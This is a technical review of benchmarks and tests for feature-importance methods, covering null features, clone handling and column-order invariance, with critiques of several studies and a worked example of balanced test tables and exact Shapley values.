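| Probability | 11 | A hidden switch selects the feature that determines Y | p, 1 − p |

In the probability family, the switch selects X₁ with probability p and X₂ otherwise. Each feature is 0 or 2 if the switch selects X₁, and 1 or 3 if it selects X₂. Y is 0 if the selected feature has the lower of its two values, and 1 if it has the higher. Which feature was selected can be determined from X₁ alone, so X₁ determines Y with probability p and otherwise contains no information about Y. The 11 datasets use p = 0, 0.1, …, 1.

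The scores p and 1 − p don't depend on accepting BP-FI. The value of v is p for X₁, 1 − p for X₂ and 1 for both together, whether v is the dependency, the share of variance explained or the mutual information in bits. The feature-alone rule, ablation and the Shapley value then all give p and 1 − p. But on the XOR datasets the three rules give (0, 0), (1, 1) and (½, ½) respectively, and the study accepts only the last.

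Pries and colleagues filled the tables with a fixed draw, in which each combination of values appears in exact proportion to its probability. Most tables have 1,000 rows. The null system's table has 2,000 because four independent bits have 16 combinations and 1,000 is not divisible by 16.

### The 18 tests and their results

Each method ran with its default settings and had one hour per dataset on a desktop processor that ran four methods at a time. The tests allowed an error of 0.01, so a null feature could score 0.01 but not 0.05. A method failed a test if any dataset gave a counterexample.

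| Test | Requirement | Passed | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scores add up to the target's dependency on all features | 1 | 466 | 1 |
| 2 | The total stays the same when a new column adds no information | 92 | 369 | 7 |
| 3 | Interchangeable features get the same score | 45 | 421 | 2 |
| 4 | No score is below 0 | 438 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | No score is above 1 | 200 | 267 | 1 |
| 6 | Each score is at least 1/n of the feature's own dependency | 97 | 370 | 1 |
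| 7 | No score exceeds the dependency on all features | 132 | 335 | 1 |
| 8 | A null feature scores 0 | 283 | 184 | 1 |
| 9 | A feature that scores 0 is null | 97 | 370 | 1 |
| 10 | If Y = X₁ and the other two features are noise, the scores are 1, 0 and 0 | 31 | 413 | 24 |
| 11 | A feature that determines the target has the top score | 141 | 326 | 1 |
| 12 | A feature with fewer bins never outscores one with more | 241 | 98 | 129 |
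| 13 | Adding a feature can raise another's score | 243 | 216 | 9 |
| 14 | Adding a feature can lower another's score | 314 | 145 | 9 |
| 15 | Adding a clone does not raise the original's score | 365 | 58 | 45 |
| 16 | Column order makes no difference | 172 | 288 | 8 |
| 17 | The two XOR features score ½ each, and added noise scores 0 | 13 | 421 | 34 |
| 18 | The scores in the probability datasets are p and 1 − p | 5 | 459 | 4 |

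Unlike the other tests, tests 13 and 14 require only that another feature's score change in the stated direction at least once. Pries and colleagues point out that a method that failed might still show such a change on other data.

BP-FI passed all 18 tests, as its proofs guarantee. The five next-best methods each passed 11. On average, methods passed about six tests, and 424 failed more than half.

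Most of the missing results in test 12 come from slow methods. The test's target has 1,000 values in 1,000 rows, so a classifier must learn 1,000 classes from one example each. At least 63 methods ran out of time on each of the three datasets in this family. One method, an estimator of SAGE values combined with the lasso, gave no result on any dataset.

Tests 1, 4 to 7 and 9 use all 28 datasets, but each is missing a result for only that one method. The slow methods were evidently judged on the datasets they finished, so some of their passes are based on less evidence than others.

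Some methods returned undefined scores. The study treated two undefined scores as equal, and three of the 92 passes in test 2 depend on this choice.

### What the null-feature tests cover

In test 8, 283 methods gave null features a score of zero and 184 did not. The null features were easy cases because each was a constant or took only two values, and the fixed draw made it exactly independent of the target and of the other columns. The test therefore could not detect whether a method favours noise with many possible values, or credits an irrelevant feature because it correlates with a useful one. Passing it is weak evidence that a method will ignore irrelevant columns in real data.

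Some of the failures probably come from rescaling. Two versions of scikit-learn's random forest importance had the right total on every dataset except the three where the total should be zero (the two in the null system and the one with a single XOR bit). This pattern is expected from software that always rescales its scores to add up to 1, because it distributes the full amount among the columns even when none is informative. A support vector method gave each of the noise features 0.5.

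The converse, test 9, was much harder, with 97 passes and 370 failures. As shown earlier, the feature-alone rule gives both XOR features zero, and ablation gives zero to a feature and its clone. These zeros follow from the rules themselves, so the software may have worked as intended. The tolerance also makes this test harder to pass, because any score between −0.01 and 0.01 counts as zero.

### Three tests related to duplication

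Test 15 checks only the no-increase requirement, that a clone must not raise the original's score. It was the second most often passed test, with 365 passes and 58 failures. The feature-alone rule, ablation and the Shapley value all meet this requirement if v never falls when a feature is added, although they treat clones very differently.

The test compares three pairs of datasets, and in one pair the column order changes as well as the number of copies. The original columns have 10, 50 and 1,000 levels, in that order. The version with the clone reverses this order and puts the clone at the end, so a higher score could be due to the new column order.

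Test 2 asks whether the total changes when a new column adds no information. It compares 11 pairs of datasets, and 369 methods failed on at least one. For 279 of them the total rose at least once, and for 232 it fell at least once. *Fundamentals of Data Science*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study as a chapter, gives the number of failures for each pair:

| Added column | Methods whose total changed |
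|---|---|
| Clone of X₁, binary system | 188 |
| Clone of the column with 1,000 levels | 95 |
| Clone of X₁, XOR | 124 |
| Constant column, null system | 163 |
| Noise bit, XOR | 117 |

Pries and colleagues call the number of unstable totals alarming. This is too harsh for clones, because a method that satisfies both equal credit and duplication invariance has to raise the total when a useful feature is cloned. The 163 changes after adding a constant column are harder to defend, since a constant contains no information, though some could be due to random variation between runs.

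Only 45 methods passed Test 3, the most alarming result of the three, but the test covers much more than equal credit for clones. It compares all features that are interchangeable under the Berkelmans-Pries dependency. In the binary system, for example, X₁, X₂ and X₃ are interchangeable because each bit rules out half of the eight possible values of Y. But if Y is treated as a number, X₃ matters far more than X₁ because it changes Y by 4 instead of 1. The three bits then account for 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21 of the variance. The collection includes linear regression, ridge regression, the lasso and correlation coefficients, for which unequal scores can be correct.

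A random forest gives another example. Its scores for the binary system with a clone and the column Y² were as follows in two runs on the same table:

| Run | Clone of X₁ | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.1 | 11.7 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| Second | 11.4 | 12.0 | 17.4 | 15.6 | 37.1 |

The clone scores higher than X₁ in one run and lower in the other, so they differ only by chance. X₂ scores about two points more than X₃ in both runs, although BP-FI gives them equal scores. This is probably because a tree can replace X₃ with a single split on Y², which separates the values 0 to 3 from 4 to 7, but needs several splits to replace X₂. Because of this gap, the forest would fail test 3 even if it treated clones perfectly.

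### An order failure can have three causes

In test 16, 172 methods passed and 288 failed. A failure can mean that the method depends on column order, but there are two other explanations.

One is randomness, which changed the forest's scores by up to 0.7, or 70 times the tolerance, when the forest ran again on the same table. Pries and colleagues did not repeat the random methods and average the results, so a forest whose scores have the same distribution for every column order would still almost certainly fail. They acknowledge that repeated runs would have given a better picture.

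The other is row order. The test uses six pairs of datasets, five of which come from the probability family. Swapping the two columns of the p = 0.1 dataset, for instance, gives the p = 0.9 dataset, but with its rows in a different order. A method that depends on row order but not column order can therefore fail the test.

One pattern does suggest that some methods really depend on order. In all five pairs, more methods gave wrong scores when the more important feature came first:

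| Probabilities compared | Failures with the more important feature second | Failures with it first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 399 | 405 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 438 | 450 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 441 | 450 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 445 | 453 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 442 | 451 |

Pries and colleagues did not expect this and offer no explanation. Random variation should not favour either arrangement, so the results of a few methods probably depend on the order of the columns or rows.

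The test can also miss real order dependence. The sixth pair is the binary system with a clone, Y² and Y³, where the second version moves the last three columns to the front. The clone stays to the left of X₁ in both versions, and Y² stays to the left of Y³. A method that gives all the credit for a duplicated feature to its leftmost copy, but otherwise ignores order, would pass test 16 because the test never changes the relative order of a feature and its clone.

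### One tolerance for every scale

An error of 0.01 is relatively larger for some methods than for others because their scores have different scales. BP-FI scores add up to at most 1, while the forest's five scores add up to about 95. If we divide the forest's scores by their total in each run, the largest change between runs is about 0.006, which is within the tolerance. Conversely, a method whose scores never exceed 0.01 would pass every comparison between scores, however differently it treats the features.

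Several tests also require scores to be on BP-FI's own scale. Multiplying all BP-FI scores by 100 to express them as percentages would make the method fail tests 1, 5, 7, 10, 17 and 18, even though it would still treat irrelevant features, clones and column order the same way.

One argument for testing exact values comes from an earlier comparison by Fryer and others, which Pries and colleagues describe. Of the seven methods compared on XOR data, six correctly gave the two features equal scores. But one of the six gave both features 3.19 and another gave both 0.265, and a test of equality can't show whether either number is meaningful. A fairer test of exact values would first convert scores to a common scale where the method allows it.

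### A model that ignores its inputs reaches the top 20

One of the 20 methods that passed the most tests, "null", explains a model from caret, an R package that gives many kinds of model a common interface. According to its manual page, *Fit a simple, non-informative model*, this model ignores the features and always predicts the most common class.

The importance scores come from another R package, vip, which Greenwell and Boehmke (2020) introduce in *Variable Importance Plots*. The study lists the method as "firm", the name of a measure that Ewald and colleagues also describe. The method scores each feature by the standard deviation of a curve showing how the model's predictions vary with that feature. If the predictions never vary, every curve is flat and every feature scores zero.

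A method that gives every feature a score of zero passes ten tests, the same number that "null" passed. Null features get the right score, clones get equal scores, the total never changes and column order has no effect. The method also passes test 11, because a feature that determines the target ties for first place. It fails only tests 1, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14, 17 and 18, which require some feature to get a nonzero score or some score to change.

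So this useless method passes the tests of all three properties in their basic form, and only six of the 468 methods passed more tests in total. The number of passes is a poor measure of quality, so the other 461 methods aren't necessarily worse than this one. Pries and colleagues caution against using it as a fair ranking, because it weights all tests equally even though giving non-negative scores is far easier than getting 11 sets of exact values right.

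### The tests favour the properties of BP-FI

Other designs would look worse under these tests even if they worked perfectly. Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), which scores a feature by the most it adds to any set, is not among the 468 methods. Suppose we compute it with the same v as BP-FI. It would pass 14 tests and fail these four:

- Tests 1 and 2, because MCI scores don't add up to a fixed total and a clone raises their sum.
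- Test 14, because adding a feature never lowers another feature's MCI, which is what its designers intended.
- Test 17, because each XOR feature has an MCI of 1 instead of ½.

Mutual information, computed for one feature at a time, passed ten tests and failed eight. This result follows from its definition. A column that determines eight equally likely values scores 3 bits, which exceeds both upper limits. The other six failures occur because scores that ignore the other features can't stay within a fixed total, detect XOR or change when a column is added. On the probability datasets, where the rules agree, mutual information was one of only five methods to get every score right.

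The totals in the main table also don't show how common a fault is among feature-importance methods. The study started with 196 base methods and combined some of them with several kinds of predictive model. Fourteen base methods, combined with 17 or 19 models each, account for 258 of the 468 entries, including 95 from five algorithms in the SHAP package. If one of those five has a fault that appears with every model, the totals include that fault 19 times.

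Pries and colleagues used default settings and did not search for better ones. They say that other settings could lead to more or fewer failures. The time limit could also have excluded methods that are accurate but slow. The researchers concede that the "correct" scores are partly a matter of opinion, although they consider their choices natural.

Whatever the totals mean, one clear violation on these datasets shows that a deterministic method lacks the property being tested, which matters if the user wants that property. But the published tables give the number of failures for each test without listing which methods failed, so anyone interested in a particular package has to run the test again.

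### Two slips in the appendix

Anyone who does so should know that the appendix describes the XOR data incorrectly. The formula is

Y = X₁(1 − X₂) + X₂(1 − X₁).

The main text uses inputs of 0 and 1, for which this is XOR. The appendix uses 1 and 2, for which Y is 0 if both inputs are 1, −1 if they differ and −4 if both are 2, so each input by itself is informative about Y. The thesis has the same discrepancy.

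The published results are consistent only with inputs of 0 and 1. BP-FI gives X₁ a score of 0 in a dataset that contains X₁ but not X₂. If the inputs were 1 and 2, learning the value of X₁ would shift the probabilities of Y by a total of ½, out of a possible 5/4, so the score would be 0.4. When the data also include X₂ and a clone of X₁, the published scores are 0.167 for each copy of X₁ and 0.667 for X₂. With inputs of 1 and 2, they would be 0.233 and 0.533.

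The other methods evidently ran on the correct data too. Pries and colleagues report that mutual information gave both XOR features a score of zero, but each would have scored half a bit if the inputs had been 1 and 2.

Unlike the main text, the appendix also adds 1 to every feature value when it defines the probability family. Y would then have three possible values instead of two whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0.1, BP-FI would give X₁ about 0.133, not the published 0.1, so this appears to be another typing error.

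### Later work

Pries and colleagues tested only classification, because regression would have required binning continuous values, and the choice of bins could change the scores. They suggested a similar study of regression methods, but neither that study nor an independent replication of this one seems to have appeared.

The closest later work is a smaller comparison from September 2026 by Raskutti and colleagues. They built ten datasets, mostly from Gaussian variables, and recorded which definitions of "null" each feature meets. They can therefore judge a score right under one definition and wrong under another, without having to decide which definition is correct.

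MinShap, which scores a feature by its smallest contribution, gave every feature zero in three of the datasets. In two of them, features that add nothing to a small set add something to a larger one, which violates the condition MinShap requires. In the third, the cause was estimation error, because the minimum of several noisy contributions tends to be too low. Tree impurity importance gave results similar to LOCO, which measures the loss from removing a feature, except in one dataset where it gave high scores to correlated proxies. Raskutti and colleagues say they aim to show which properties of the data affect each method, and do not rank the methods.

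## Tests on models whose behaviour is known

Well-designed data are not enough to test a method that explains a trained model, because the model may not use the features that the designers intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on synthetic images with two kinds of clue, objects in the centre and objects at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A method that scored the central objects zero would be right about this network, but it would fail a test that counted both kinds of object as relevant.

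A tester who builds a model by setting every weight by hand can see from its formula which features affect the output and which are interchangeable. The tester can then check whether a feature-importance method gives unused features a score of zero and interchangeable features equal scores.

Tests on a known model can't settle claims about the data. By design, conditional Shapley values can give credit to an unused copy of a feature the model uses, so failing a test for unused features would not be a defect for someone who wants to explain the data.

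### A feature that cancels out

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) paired hand-built neural networks with synthetic datasets, each pair isolating one kind of behaviour. They ran seven methods from Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, on 1,000 rows per test and five random versions of each network. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same data.

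One pair tests irrelevant features. The network computes a number called a logit for each class, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Some features add the same amount to every logit. With two classes and the logits x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, the probability of the first class is

e^(x₁ + x₃) / (e^(x₁ + x₃) + e^(x₂ + x₃)) = e^(x₁) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂)).

The feature x₃ cancels, so it cannot change a probability and its score should be zero. The error measure is the average squared score of such features.

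Six methods had an error of zero on the hand-built networks: Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, Kernel SHAP, sampled Shapley values and two versions of LIME. The seventh, DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, had an error of 62.9.

The cause was that Captum's code differed from the original design of DeepLIFT. The designers recommend explaining the logits and then subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. Captum did the subtraction when explaining probabilities but omitted it for logits. The error was zero for logits with the subtraction and 0.99 without it, which is reasonable because x₃ does affect each logit.

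On the trained networks, DeepLIFT's error was only 0.002, among the lowest of the seven. A test that used only trained networks would have missed the bug.

### Correct answers that depend on an order

For features that interact, the "correct" scores in XAI-Units are more debatable. In one test, a feature c changes the weight of another feature x. Suppose the weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1, and we explain the row x = 1, c = 1, where the output is 3, against the reference x = 0, c = 0. Lee and colleagues' formula gives x a score of 3 and c a score of 0, although c triples the output. The Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for c.

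In another test, c cancels x. If x = 1 contributes 1 and c = 1 removes it, the formula gives x a score of 1 and c a score of −1, but the Shapley values are ½ and −½. Both formulas score each feature by how much it changes the output when features are added in a fixed order, which is c then x in the first test and x then c in this one. An exact Shapley method would therefore have a positive error in both tests.

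A fairer test of symmetry uses the logical AND of ten inputs. When all ten are true, they are interchangeable, and the formula gives each a score of 0.2. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients matched these scores exactly. Sampled Shapley values had a mean squared error of 0.010, and Kernel SHAP had 0.355, although both methods estimate Shapley values. Lee and colleagues link Kernel SHAP's errors to its use of a linear model to approximate the network. But that linear fit gives exact Shapley values for any network if it includes every set of features, so sampling too few sets is a more likely cause.

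### A network that counts coloured pixels

AttributionLab uses a hand-built image classifier with 17 layers. Each image contains patches of different colours on a plain background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one. Every pixel of a colour adds the same amount to that colour's count, so a feature-importance method should give pixels of the same colour equal scores.

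DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values using DeepLIFT's backward pass, found the coloured pixels but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This clearly violates symmetry, but DeepSHAP still passed the overall test, which ignores signs.

A method passed if its F₁ score was at least 0.5. The F₁ score combines precision (the share of credit on relevant pixels) with recall (how fully the method credits those pixels). This threshold is low, since a method with perfect recall could pass with two thirds of its credit on irrelevant pixels. Zhang and colleagues say that passing doesn't establish that a method is faithful.

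Integrated Gradients passed when the reference was the true background colour, a dark grey, and failed with the usual black reference. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image, also needed the right reference. The network responds unpredictably to colours it was not designed for, including black, as a trained network might. LIME, which scores groups of pixels, failed with one grouping algorithm and passed with two others.

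### Null patches inside images

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, leave a trained image classifier as it is and construct inputs to suit it. Starting from random noise, they optimise two patches of pixels:

1. The working patch raises the network's output for class A.
2. The null patch raises the output for class B, but leaves the output for class A unchanged, whether or not the working patch is present.

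With only two patches, these two conditions fully define a null feature. An explanation of class A should therefore give the null patch a score of zero. But the optimisation can only make the patch approximately null, so a tiny score would not be a counterexample.

In a second experiment, each of two patches is enough to produce the same output for class A, and so are both together. The patches are interchangeable and should get equal credit. Nine methods gave these results:

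| Method | Credit to the null patch (0 is best) | Correlation between interchangeable patches (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.05 | −0.68 |
| GradCAM | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| IBA | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.45 | −0.57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Plain gradient | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.22 |

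The first column shows averages over 1,000 generated images. Khakzar and colleagues describe it as the null patch's share of all the credit, but they also say it leaves out the background. Values around 1 make more sense as the ratio of the null patch's credit to the working patch's.

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, so it avoids the null patch but tends to choose one of two interchangeable patches and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation credits the null patch and both interchangeable patches, and Khakzar and colleagues warn that it may credit the interchangeable patches only because it credits everything.

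Correlation is also a poor measure of equal credit. Suppose a method divides a fixed total of 1 between the patches, and the scores are (0.51, 0.49) for one image and (0.49, 0.51) for the next. The scores are nearly equal in both images, but their correlation is −1. A method that always gave the second patch a tenth of the first one's score would have a correlation of 1.

### Three kinds of irrelevance

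Integrated Gradients had no error on the hand-built networks in XAI-Units' test of irrelevant features, but it passed AttributionLab only with the right reference. It also gave the null patch about half as much credit as the working patch. These results are consistent because the features are irrelevant by different definitions.

The feature that cancels out in XAI-Units is unused, so Integrated Gradients must give it zero attribution. The model in AttributionLab does use background pixels, since painting one in a counted colour would change the count. Such a pixel is null only if the reference is the background colour.

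The null patch is a weaker case still, because it is null only when we compare the complete patch with noise. For example, let p and q be the strengths of the null patch and the working patch, from 0 (noise) to 1 (complete), and suppose that the output is

f(p, q) = q + p(1 − p)q.

The output is q whether p is 0 or 1, so the null patch's Shapley value is 0. But the slope in p at the point (1, 1) is −1. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and gives the null patch −1/6. Neither method breaks its own axiom, because the output does depend on p between 0 and 1.

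The two image suites give similar results for GradCAM, which uses the activations of a late layer, and IBA, which adds noise inside the network to find the regions the output depends on. Both methods assign fairly little importance to the null patch and pass AttributionLab's test for pixels that raise the output.

The null-patch test and AttributionLab give different results for Extremal Perturbation and DeepSHAP. Extremal Perturbation did best on the null patch, but in AttributionLab its selected region included many irrelevant pixels. The null-patch measure doesn't count credit that falls on the background, which could explain the difference. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels in AttributionLab but credited the null patch as much as the working one, possibly because it credits anything that differs strongly from its reference.

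### Trained models with a known pattern

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 22 tests from earlier papers and ran more than 16 methods on them. Each test trains a model, freezes it and checks the scores for a pattern, such as a tie between two symmetric symptoms, cough and fever. Checking for patterns avoids a problem in the 468-method study, where a method could fail just because its scores were on a different scale.

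No method passed every test. Each method ran once per test, with default settings and no fixed seed, to imitate a typical user, so a method that involves randomness could pass or fail by luck. Belaid and colleagues also combine each method's results into a single score, which makes it easier to choose a method but doesn't show which properties the method lacks.

Because these models are trained, their behaviour is less certain than that of the models in XAI-Units. One test uses images of handwritten digits in which the edge pixels are always black. The network is expected not to use them. But if the software codes black as 0, the training error does not change the weights on those pixels, because each weight's update is proportional to its pixel's value. Unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights, these weights keep their random starting values, and a white pixel at the edge would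 change the output. The edge pixels are null if missing pixels take their values from the data, but the network still uses them.

XAI-Units has a similar problem in its only language-model test. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle", and both gave the response every time. Removing one token at a time assigned essentially all the credit to the trigger word in one version, a score of 1.00, but the same method scored 0.08 in the other. We therefore can't infer from what a model outputs how strongly each word affects its probabilities.

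### Metamorphic testing

Sometimes we know how a result should change when the input changes, even though we don't know what the result should be. Metamorphic testing, which *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* traces to Chen and others in 1998, uses this knowledge to find bugs. For example, without knowing the correct standard deviation of a list of numbers, we can check that it doubles when we double every number and stays the same when we shuffle the list.

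Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, applied the idea to programs that predict classes. Their relations include one about column order and one about uninformative features:

- Rearranging the columns in the training and test data leaves the predictions unchanged.
- Adding a column that is equally associated with every class leaves the predictions unchanged.

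The second relation holds for the naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the probabilities of the feature values in each class and divides by the total over all classes. A value that is equally likely in every class contributes the same factor to the numerator and the denominator, so the factor cancels. The relation does not hold for every good classifier. In the XOR example, the second coin toss is equally associated with both classes, yet adding it to the first makes perfect predictions possible. Xie and colleagues therefore distinguish relations that a correct program must satisfy from those that users merely expect.

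The first relation becomes order invariance when applied to importance scores. The requirements for clones are also metamorphic relations, since they compare scores before and after adding a column. Several tests in the 468-method study already had this form.

Passing such tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. Xie and colleagues deliberately inserted 24 faults into classifier programs, and their relations caught 19. In *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, Saha and Kanewala (2019) did the same with 709 faults in a nearest-neighbour program, and 11 relations from the same set caught only 105 (14.8%).

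### Equally accurate models

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied metamorphic testing to SHAP and LIME in June 2026. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then shifted features by a fixed amount in 50 test rows and checked five relations. The table shows how often each failed:

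| Relation | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-scored feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
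| Shifting a feature with a score near zero changes neither the prediction nor the scores much | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features' effects are in the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The fourth relation is similar to asking whether a feature with a zero score must be null. About 30% of the features that looked irrelevant still mattered when shifted. Spieker and colleagues stress that a violation does not necessarily mean the method failed.

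Even exact scores can violate these relations. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 10x₂, both features average 0, and we explain the row (2, 0). The interventional Shapley values are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because x₂ is at its average. Shifting x₁ by 0.5 changes the prediction by 0.5, and shifting x₂ by the same amount changes it by 5. So x₂ scores zero but has ten times the effect of x₁, which breaks the first and fourth relations. This happens because Shapley values measure what a feature contributes relative to a reference, whereas the relations measure how sensitive the prediction is to a further change.

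Shifting a feature can also create unrealistic rows. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues tested Insertion, a measure that adds pixels in order of their scores and tracks the output, by comparing its ranking of importance methods with the ranking based on the known answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.02 when it responded to them unpredictably.

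None of the five relations rearranges the columns or adds a clone, so the experiment says nothing about order invariance or duplication.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, do test what happens as one feature gradually becomes a copy of another. Their Explanation Reliability Index, from February 2026, measures how much scores change under small disturbances. One of its parts concerns redundant features:

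1. Construct x₂ = αx₁ + √(1 − α²) Z, where Z is independent noise. If x₁ and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, so does x₂, and its correlation with x₁ is α.
2. Score all the features, then delete the score of x₂.
3. Separately, merge the pair by deleting x₂ and replacing x₁ with x₁ + αx₁. Score the merged input.
4. Measure the distance between the two lists of scores, and average it over the noise and a range of values of α. This average is the drift Δ, and the reliability is 1/(1 + Δ).

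The redundancy axiom requires the distance to approach zero as α approaches 1.

I don't think this is the right standard, because step 3 merges the values of both features while step 2 discards one of the scores. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, and both features equal x. The interventional Shapley values are both x, so deleting the second leaves x. The merged feature has the value 2x. If the merged model returns this value, the prediction is unchanged and the merged feature's score is 2x. The distance is therefore |x|, even though the two original scores also add up to 2x. Adding the two scores instead of deleting one would make the distance zero.

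A method would pass only if it gave x₁ a score of 2x before the merge. With equal credit, x₂ would also get 2x, and the scores would add up to twice the prediction. So the axiom, like duplication invariance, conflicts with the combination of efficiency and equal credit. A simpler test of duplication invariance is to add an exact copy of a feature and compare the original's score before and after.

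The paper's appendix instead defines the drift by replacing x₂ with a near-copy of x₁ and comparing the scores before and after, without merging anything. If x₂ already equals x₁, the replacement changes nothing at α = 1, so every deterministic method passes, including one that gives all the credit to the first column. The paper also proves that reliability approaches 1 as α approaches 1, but the proof assumes that the method is already consistent under merging.

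### What the index found

Sengupta and colleagues tested the redundancy requirement on brain recordings, smartphone motion sensors and Norwegian electricity demand. The reported drifts were as follows:

| Method | Brain recordings | Motion sensors | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.914 | 0.765 | 0.977 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
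| Permutation importance | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Random scores | 7.09 | 31.79 | 5.65 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A drift of 0.97 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.51. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that redundancy is a major weakness of popular methods. But the same results include a drift of −0.29 between versions of a model, and an average distance cannot be negative. Permutation importance also does about as badly as Integrated Gradients, although the appendix gives it as an example of a method that handles redundancy well.

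A further test used a duplicated motion sensor. Integrated Gradients gave the original an importance of 0.42 and the copy 0.40, and its redundancy score was 0.93, where 1 is best. HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, gave them 0.58 and 0.52, a larger gap, but its redundancy score was 1.00. Random importance scores also got a redundancy score of 1.00, so a high redundancy score is not evidence that a method handles copies sensibly.

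MCIR, the only method with no drift, comes from the same group's earlier work. It compares the information that a feature adds to its most correlated neighbours with the information in the whole group:

MCIR = (information added) / (information added + information in the group, including the feature).

Sengupta and colleagues say that MCIR's drift is zero by construction, but the formula gives a nonzero drift. If Y = X is a fair coin toss and the data contain X and a clone, neither column adds anything to the other, so both score 0. After the merge, the single column adds 1 bit and the group contains 1 bit, so it scores ½. MCIR therefore has the same fault as ablation, which also gives both copies of a perfect predictor a score of 0.

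## How to test a method for the three properties

Anyone can test a package by building two small datasets that differ in exactly one respect, running the method on both and comparing the scores. If the method involves no randomness, one clear violation shows that it lacks the property being tested. Most of the work is making sure that nothing else caused the violation and that a useless method couldn't pass.

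### Write down the claim

A test starts with a claim precise enough to be false. For example, "adding a clone leaves every existing score unchanged" is testable, but "the method handles duplicates well" is too vague. A claim about irrelevant features must specify whether they are unused or null and, if null, under which v. A claim about column order must specify whether the scores themselves stay the same or only their distribution over many runs.

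The claim must also say whether it concerns the model or the data, because the correct scores for the same table can differ.

### A balanced table

The example table has four columns. X₁ and X₂ are independent bits, C is a clone of X₁, and N is an unrelated bit. The target Y is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the eight combinations of X₁, X₂ and N appears 100 times, which makes 800 rows.

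With equal counts, Y is 1 in exactly half the rows for any given values of X₁, C and N, and also for any given values of X₂ and N. A set of columns therefore determines Y if it contains X₂ and at least one of X₁ and C, and otherwise carries no information about Y.

A random draw would spoil this. Pries and colleagues list the counts from one random draw of 1,000 rows of three bits. If we use those counts for X₁, X₂ and N, Y is 1 in 50.9% of the rows with N = 0 and 47.1% of the rows with N = 1. Their method would give N a score of 0.013, outside their tolerance of 0.01, so a tester would record a failure even though the score is correct for that sample.

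Balancing every pair of columns can still leave N equal to Y. This happens in the four rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), where the third column is the XOR of the first two. If the method needs separate training and test rows, each part should contain all eight combinations equally often.

### The exact Shapley values

Let v(S) be 1 if the columns in S determine Y, and 0 otherwise. Because the table is balanced, the share of variance explained by the best model and the mutual information in bits both equal v(S). v(S) is 1 for six of the 16 sets: {X₁, X₂}, {C, X₂} and {X₁, C, X₂}, each with or without N.

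With four features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/4 to the empty set and to the set of all three other features, and 1/12 to each set of one or two of them.

- X₁ adds 1 to {X₂} and to {X₂, N}, so it scores 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The same holds for C.
- X₂ adds 1 to {X₁}, {C}, {X₁, C}, {X₁, N} and {C, N}, with a weight of 1/12 each, and to {X₁, C, N}, with a weight of 1/4. It scores 5/12 + 3/12 = 2/3.
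- N never adds anything, so it scores 0.

For a Shapley method that explains the data, the correct scores for (X₁, C, X₂, N) are therefore (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0).

Now suppose the method explains a handwritten model that computes the XOR of X₁ and X₂ and ignores C and N. If v is interventional, meaning it fills in missing features from random rows, the correct scores are ½ each for X₁ and X₂ and 0 each for C and N. A tester who hasn't decided whether the scores should describe the model or the data could mark either answer wrong.

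### Three pairs of tables

Each pair tests one property:

| Change | Shapley values before | Shapley values after | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add N | X₁ ½, X₂ ½ | X₁ ½, X₂ ½, N 0 | N scores zero |
| Add C | X₁ ½, X₂ ½, N 0 | X₁ 1/6, X₂ 2/3, N 0, C 1/6 | Equal credit: X₁ and C score the same. Duplication invariance: X₁, X₂ and N keep their scores |
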